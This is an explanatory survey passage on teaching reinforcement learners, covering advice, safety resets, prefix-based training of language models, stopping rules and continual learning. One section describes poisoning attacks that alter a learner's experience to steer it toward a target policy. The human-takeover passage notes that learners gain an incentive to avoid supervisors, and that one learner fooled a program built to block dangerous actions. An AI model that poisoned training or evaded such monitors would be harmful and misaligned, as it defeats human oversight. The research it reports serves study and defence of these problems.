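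### Advice, resets and human takeover

Most practical methods for neural learners, such as advice, resets and partial solutions, are meant to help the learner earn more reward, or earn it sooner or more safely. Unlike in NavTeach, the learner may end up with any policy that does so.

Torrey and Taylor studied action advice, in which a trained teacher tells the learner what to do but can only do so a limited number of times. The learner follows the advice and treats it as a lucky piece of exploration, so it credits the executed action. The teacher can't see the learner's values. It uses one of four rules:

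- **Early advising:** advise in the first states the learner meets.
- **Importance advising:** advise only where the teacher's own values for the best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting:** have the learner announce its action, and step in only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** do the same, but predict the learner's action from its past behaviour.

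In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Some learners represented the game with 16 simple features and others with 7 carefully designed ones. When teacher and learner used the same features and algorithm, early advising clearly helped the 16-feature learners but made no significant difference to the 7-feature ones. Importance advising helped both, and correcting mistakes helped more. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, with predictions that were right 79% of the time for the 16-feature learners and 86% for the 7-feature ones. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, predictions were right only about half the time, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising.

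The comparison somewhat favours the last three rules. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and learner and reported the best, whereas early advising has no threshold to tune.

Some learners surpassed their teachers. On its own, a 16-feature learner reaches about 2,600 points a game and a 7-feature learner about 3,800, yet a 16-feature teacher could speed up a 7-feature learner's progress by correcting its mistakes. Requiring these learners to match their teacher's policy exactly would have held them back. If a learner's starting action values are high, it keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried and is slow to repeat the advised ones, so Torrey and Taylor started them low.

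Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how a teacher can learn when to give its limited advice. They found that when choosing an adviser, it is important to consider both its average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended advice to teams of neural learners with no fixed teacher. Each learner estimates how well it knows a state, and these estimates determine who advises whom.

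A teacher can also let the learner act and then rescue it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give the teacher a set of ready-made resets. When the learner enters a dangerous state, the teacher overrides the next state by resetting the learner to a safe one. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. To stop the learner from relying on rescues, the method sets a limit on them and penalises the learner for exceeding it.

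The teacher mainly decides which reset to use at each stage. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid, a gentle reset put the learner back one step. Learners found the goal but stopped improving, because they relied on recoveries that the real task didn't allow. A harsh reset sent the learner back to the start, and learners couldn't explore far enough to find the goal. The best sequence began with the gentle reset, then switched to the harsh one. The teacher found it by training 30 learners in turn and adjusting the sequence after each.

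Turchetta and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, where the learner must land a spacecraft on a flat pad in rugged terrain. The "narrow" reset kept the craft close to a safe path, and the "wide" reset gave the craft more room.

| Resets during training | Successful landings afterwards | Average failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 3.4 |
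| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 1.6 |

The sequence of resets prevented nearly all the failures during training and lowered the rate of successful landings by less than two percentage points. It also worked without further tuning for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller network. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) later removed the need for earlier generations of learners by using simple rules to adjust a safety budget during training.

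Turchetta and colleagues used self-driving cars as their motivating example because much of the training has to take place on real roads. The usual safeguard is a person who can take the wheel, which again raises the question of which action to credit. Suppose the car drifts towards the edge of the road and the supervisor steers it back. If the car credits the executed action, it learns that steering back is good, but not what happens if it keeps drifting. If it credits its own choice without a penalty, drifting appears safe because the car always ends up back in its lane. A penalty for each takeover corrects this, but also gives the learner an incentive to avoid the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a second program learned to block dangerous actions, and the learner found inputs that fooled that program.

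### Starting a language model partway through a solution

Teachers now use start-state overrides to train language models on difficult mathematics. A model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem and everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

This reward is useless when the model never succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a correct one less than 1% of the time. In the other groups, all eight attempts earn 0, so none differs from the average and the policy doesn't change. *POPE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in one widely used training set.

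*Reuse your FLOPs* by Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) presents a method called PrefixRL, which starts some attempts partway through a correct solution.

1. Choose 1,000 problems that the model failed in all of 512 attempts.
2. Sample further attempts from the original model until each problem has one correct solution.
3. Cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and keep the part before each cut. This part is called the prefix.
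4. Add each prefix to its problem, which gives 3,000 prefixed problems, and keep the 1,000 originals.
5. Let the model complete all 4,000 in its own way, with several attempts at each.
6. Score the final answers and update the model on the tokens it wrote, but not on those in the prefix.

The teacher changes only the start state and keeps the original rewards. Step 6 avoids the credit problem because the model never updates on an action it didn't choose. The prefix only makes success more likely. If it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30%, about 94% of groups of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones, and the model can learn from the difference.

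Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with training the model to imitate the same correct solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the computation, counting the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its accuracy on the original training problems, without prefixes, was 45 percentage points higher for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 30 points higher for a Qwen model with 4 billion. The Llama model's success rate on the 2025 AIME, a competition that wasn't in the training data, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes written by the Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama model as its own.

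The theory resembles that of NavTeach. Setlur and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of attempts ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. The growth is only polynomial with prefixes, because the learner can master the last steps first and work backwards, much as NavTeach teaches the farthest states first. They also prove that adding the prefixed problems does not change which policies are best, provided the network can represent a policy that writes all the correct solutions.

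In the experiments, however, no prefix was shorter than 40% of the solution, so the model had to learn the early steps in some other way, partly through its shared weights. Even when Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, the model got better at solving the originals from the beginning. They call this "back-generalization" and note that it is impossible with a table, where practice in later states would leave the earlier entries unchanged. The weight sharing that made the hall wrong in the example helps the teacher here, but the benefit is limited, since training only on very long prefixes took many more steps to have an effect.

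The teacher doesn't control which solution the model ends up with. On one problem, over half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's completions used it. During training, the model gradually shifted from this theorem to Dirichlet's, which under 2% of its completions had used at the start. It made the same shift when it solved the problem without a prefix. This is good if the goal is correct answers, but a prefix is therefore a poor way to teach a particular method.

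Other work in 2026 varies the prefix. POPE takes short prefixes from solutions by people or other expert sources. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the prefix during training. A longer prefix almost always raises the success rate, so the teacher can adjust the length to keep each problem usefully difficult. Before reinforcement learning starts, *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) trains the model on solutions that combine its own reasoning with an expert's, which is like giving a Q-learner a better starting table.

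### Mixing expert attempts with the learner's own

A teacher can also add complete expert solutions to the learner's own attempts and have the learner update on them. This brings back the credit problem, because a policy-gradient learner then has to update on actions that another policy chose. The standard correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the learner's probability of the action to the expert's. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the expert gives it 0.9, the factor is 0.011, and ten such tokens give a factor of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the factors across a whole solution makes the updates far too erratic, while limiting the factor for each token introduces a bias. In tests by Setlur and colleagues, PrefixRL outperformed one such method and LUFFY, which also uses expert attempts, by more than 10 percentage points on competition problems outside the training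 set.

In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model as a teacher that can take over partway through the learner's attempts. The teacher takes over when its own most likely next token signals reconsideration and none of the learner's five most likely tokens does. It writes a limited stretch of text, then hands control back. The learner updates on the whole text, including the teacher's part.

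The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the learner's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.1, the reward is 1.6. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −1.6, and if they are equal, it is zero. The reward therefore depends on the learner's current policy, as it does in adaptive teaching. This method, known as distillation, does have a chosen policy, the teacher's own. But a learner much smaller than the teacher may be unable to match that policy exactly, and the experiments measure correct answers rather than how close the match is.

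A model that solves problems well may still be a poor teacher, because a teacher has to continue from reasoning that already contains the learner's mistakes. Ma, Liu and colleagues therefore first train the teacher to reach correct answers from the learner's unfinished attempts. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks for learners with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights.

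| Training | 1.7 billion | 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 9.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 30.8% | 24.4% |
| Distillation without takeovers | 39.4% | 27.4% |
| Distillation with takeovers | 45.4% | 29.6% |
| The same, with a teacher trained on unfinished attempts | 47.7% | 30.8% |

For the larger learner, the takeovers added about 6 points, and the teacher's special training added another 2.3. The second gain is small, but it persisted in a repeat of the comparison with three random seeds.

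### Steering neural learners to a chosen policy through rewards

Attackers have come closer than helpful teachers to the original aim of teaching a chosen policy. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attack on policy-gradient learners that doesn't require knowledge of the environment. After the learner collects a batch of experience, the attacker may alter the states, actions or rewards in it, and the learner then updates its policy on the altered batch.

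The attacker keeps a copy of the learner's policy, or an estimate of it if the network is hidden, and uses this to predict how changing a batch would affect the next policy. For a targeted attack, it looks for the change that brings the policy closest to the target. It can alter only a limited number of batches, and each by a limited amount, so it chooses the batches where a small change would move the policy most. Sun and colleagues report that this can make learners converge to a target policy, but they don't prove that the learned policy will match the target in every state.

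Their other attack minimises the learner's reward, and they put more effort into it. They consider it harder because the attacker must first discover which policy is bad, whereas an attacker given a target policy can measure the distance to it directly.

Xu and colleagues list practical weaknesses of this approach. The attacker must know the learner's update rule, see a whole batch before changing it, and have more computing power than the learner. The method also works only on learners that update on fresh experience from their current policy. Xu and colleagues use a simpler attack that gives the learner rewards from a fixed, false reward function. This is the method of altering the environment once, but they have to assume, without proof, that the learner would come close to the best policy in any unchanging environment and mostly choose near-best actions.

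That attack only aims for poor performance, but similar reasoning underlies the 2023 black-box attack, which penalises every non-target action to teach a chosen policy. The result is still approximate. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the learner will almost never choose exactly the target value, so Xu and colleagues measure the distance between actions. Success in the 2026 benchmark experiments on approximately linear tasks was also judged by behaviour.

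## When to stop, and whether the policy lasts

A teacher that can read the Q-table knows exactly when to stop. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the teacher ends training as soon as the highest-valued action in every row matches the target, and the learner makes no more updates.

The entries in the learner's Q-table may still rank the actions in the opposite order to their true returns. This does no harm as long as the learner only uses the table to pick the highest-valued action in each state. The guarantee therefore depends on freezing the policy. If the policy isn't frozen, the teacher can guarantee only that it matched the target at one moment.

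Freezing the learner also prevents later teachers from changing its policy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. An attacker can still fool a frozen learner by altering what it perceives, such as a few pixels in a video game, but this doesn't change the policy.

### What true rewards do to a taught policy

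Suppose the teacher leaves but the learner keeps updating on the environment's own rewards. In one state, the target action has a true value of 0.9, but the teacher has raised its entry to 1.1, just above the only other action's entry of 1.0. The learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, the other action's entry stays at 1.0, ties go to the target action, and the learner doesn't explore. The table shows the target action's entry after each visit, and what happens if the teacher raises it to 2.0 instead.

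| Visits without the teacher | Entry raised to 1.1 | Entry raised to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 (tie) | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.95 (target loses) | 1.18 |
| 3 | | 1.04 |
| 4 | | 0.97 (target loses) |

Each visit halves the distance between the entry and the true return. The second teacher left a margin ten times as large, 1.0 instead of 0.1, but the policy lasted only until the fourth visit instead of the second. Even with an entry of 100, it would last only until the tenth. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two policies would last until visits 69 and 239, but the teacher would need 50 times as much extra reward to raise the entry by the same amount.

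A margin lasts longer if the teacher creates it by lowering the rival action's entry. Suppose the target action's entry is at its true value of 0.9, and the teacher has lowered the rival's entry to 0.8, below its true value of 1.0. A learner that never explores won't try the rival again, so the policy lasts indefinitely. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner tries the rival on one visit in ten. The rival's entry rises to 0.9 on the first try and 0.95 on the second, so the policy lasts about 20 visits on average, compared with two in the first example.

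If a Q-learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates shrink suitably, it ends up with the optimal policy, however large a margin the teacher's table gives a worse one. This is the extreme case of the safety threshold that Zhang and colleagues proved for small changes to the rewards. It helps a teacher whose target is the optimal policy, although the learner may depart from that policy for a while as inflated table entries settle. Any other teacher has to stop the learner from updating or keep altering its experience. A fixed altered environment does the latter, and this takes less and less effort if the learner gradually stops exploring.

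### Neural networks change their minds quickly

A neural learner that matches the target policy can stop matching it after a single update, even if the rewards stay the same. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the top-rated action changes in deep Q-networks that play Atari games. In a typical run, one update changed it in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance had settled, the figure was still about 5%. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

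Many of these changes barely affect the score, but a teacher with an exact target has to count every one. Larger gaps between action values reduce the churn. A training method that widens these gaps by artificially lowering the values of inferior actions reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it.

The teacher should therefore freeze the network before testing it. In a large task, the teacher can check only a random sample of states. If the network's top action matches the target in all of 300 randomly drawn states, the teacher can be 95% confident that the learned policy is wrong in fewer than 1% of states, weighted by how often the sampling method draws them.

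### Learners that never stop

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, say that most reinforcement learners stop learning once deployed. They argue that a learner should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex to master beforehand. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Deploying a model and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This approach led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

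The argument assumes that the reward measures what the designer wants. If the teacher chose a target because the reward is misleading, continued learning from that reward will undo the teaching. But some teachers are only meant to give the learner a good start. *RetireOPD* (2026) describes a teacher for language-model agents that stops teaching once the learner is competent. In simulated household tasks, the teacher sometimes gave low scores to the learner's choices in successful attempts, so continued teaching could conflict with the reward.

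When learning never ends, the teacher needs a different measure of success. Zhang and colleagues count the steps on which the learner's policy differs from the target policy in any state that matters. Rakhsha and colleagues use the share of steps on which the learner's action doesn't match the target policy, because the learner may never settle on one policy. Huang and colleagues score the policy after a fixed number of steps.

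These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the target policy in the four rooms with blue and green doors is to always take the green door. One robot ranks the green door highest in every room but explores on 10% of steps. Another never explores and goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen, but it would take the blue door in the study and the pantry.

| Measure | First robot | Second robot |
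|---|---|---|
| Steps off target | No further steps | Every step |
| Share of mismatched actions | 10% | 0% |
| Final policy, scored by rooms with the right top action | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Counting steps off target suits a teacher who can read the table and cares about rare situations, such as an emergency. The share of mismatched actions suits a teacher who sees only behaviour, or whose losses grow with each wrong action, but it can miss errors in states the learner doesn't visit. A final-policy score is the natural choice when training has a deadline and the policy will then be frozen, but it doesn't show what the learner would do after further updates.

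Holding a learner to a target also costs money in some settings. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator that pays players to adopt a better way of playing a repeated game. They prove that any fixed total budget is too small if the game goes on long enough. Once the money runs out, the players can go back to playing as they did before, and the paid rounds make up a shrinking share of the average.

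The average payment per round can still shrink to zero. If the mediator sees the players' full strategies, the bound on this average falls like 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the mediator sees only the players' moves in a game with several stages, the bound falls like 1/T^(1/8), and the mediator must be able to make larger single payments as T grows. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.1 and about 0.32 after 10,000 rounds.

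### When only some states or actions matter

A partial target, which specifies acceptable actions in only some states, makes the stopping rule easier to meet. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the teacher can stop once the highest Q-value among the acceptable actions in each target state exceeds the highest among the other actions. If only five of 100 states are targets, the teacher checks five rows of the Q-table and can leave the other 95 with whatever values they got while it steered the learner through those states.

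Accepting several actions is more complicated if they lead to different places. Suppose either "dock" or "move" is acceptable in the kitchen, and moving leads to the hall. An attacker with a limited total budget may be able to make docking beat every unacceptable action in the kitchen, but not to teach the target action in the hall. If the learner prefers moving to docking, it enters the hall and the attack fails. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore combine acceptable policies in one calculation only when they all visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

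### A test for a teacher who sees only actions

A teacher that can't read a reinforcement learner's Q-table has to judge what it has learned from its behavior, as teachers of people do with their students. According to *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment* (2021), simple teaching systems stop after three to five correct answers in a row, while Bayesian ones stop when they are 95% certain that the student has the skill. A teacher can also use a run of correct actions to decide when to stop teaching a reinforcement learner, if it knows the learner's exploration rate.

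Suppose there are 100 states with two actions each, and the learner takes its lower-rated action on 10% of visits. The teacher watches four visits to each state and requires the target action every time. A state where the learner still prefers the wrong action passes this test with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Even if the learner prefers the wrong action in all 100 states, the chance that any of them passes is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 1%.

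The chance of wrongly passing a given untaught learner is therefore also below 1%, and in fact at most 0.01%, because every wrong state would have to pass. The 1% figure matters when a teacher works through the states one at a time and moves on whenever one passes.

For S states and a permitted total risk of δ, the required run is

n = ln(S/δ) / ln(1/p), rounded up

where p is the chance that the learner takes the target action in a state where it prefers another. With five actions, p is 0.1/4 = 0.025, and three in a row are enough. Under the textbook definition of the exploration rate, p is 0.05 with two actions. The teacher still needs four, because three would give a total risk of 1.25%.

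The calculation assumes that the learner's values don't change during the test. A teacher who could read the table could keep them fixed by giving the "maintain" reward, but a teacher who sees only actions can't calculate that reward, so somebody has to switch off the updates. The calculation also assumes that the learner decides independently on each visit whether to explore. If it sometimes repeats an exploratory action for several visits, a single decision to explore could produce the whole run.

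Passing a test is only evidence that the learner has the right policy. *Quantifying Precision in Measurement of Individualized, Evidence-Based Learning Across Sessions* (2026), a paper on behavioural therapy, similarly criticises equating a person's mastery with the score needed to pass. Four correct responses out of five and eight out of ten are both 80%, but the longer session provides more evidence.

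### How a stopping decision goes wrong

The four-in-a-row test fails most well-taught learners. In a correctly taught state, exploration interrupts the run 34% of the time, so about 34 of the 100 states fail at the first attempt. The teacher has to test those again, and each new attempt gives a wrong state another chance to pass by exploration alone. If the teacher watches 100 wrong states for 100 visits each and accepts any run of four, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%.

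Animal researchers face the same problem. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, a bird passed a ten-trial session if it made seven correct choices in a row or nine in total. With two options per trial, a bird that guesses has about a 2% chance of passing a single session, but about a 21% chance of passing at least one of ten. The researchers adjusted their statistics for the number of sessions.

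A better rule for repeated testing is to count target actions minus other actions in each state, and to pass the state when the lead reaches five. A state with the wrong preference has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever reaching that lead, so the chance of wrongly passing any of 100 states is below 0.2%, however long the teacher watches. A correctly taught state passes after about six visits on average.

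A state where two actions have equal values can pass both tests. If the learner breaks ties at random, it takes each action half the time, so the state passes the four-in-a-row test 6% of the time and eventually reaches a lead of five. An even mix of actions is a sign of this kind of tie. If the learner always breaks ties in favour of the target action, it follows the target policy until a small update makes the other action's value higher. A teacher that can't see the value table can't detect this second kind of tie after training, so it should train until the target action's value is clearly higher than the others.

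Unvisited states appear in the record as missing observations, not as wrong actions. The second robot in the four rooms never makes a visible mistake, but the teacher has no observations from the study or the pantry. Once the updates are off, the teacher can't use rewards to steer the robot there, so it has to choose the start state or wait for the robot to explore. The first robot, which explores on 10% of steps, spends only about 5% of its time in each of those two rooms.

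A correct decision to stop teaching can become outdated when the environment changes. Behdin and colleagues describe four sources of change: the learner's own actions, outside events, new goals, and situations that never came up in training. At Lyft, for example, each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver, which changes the options for later matches. After such a change, a frozen policy's actions still match the target, but its results get worse. If the learner is still updating, its actions may also start to depart from the target. The teacher therefore has to monitor both results and actions, and may need to choose a new target policy if a frozen learner's results get worse.
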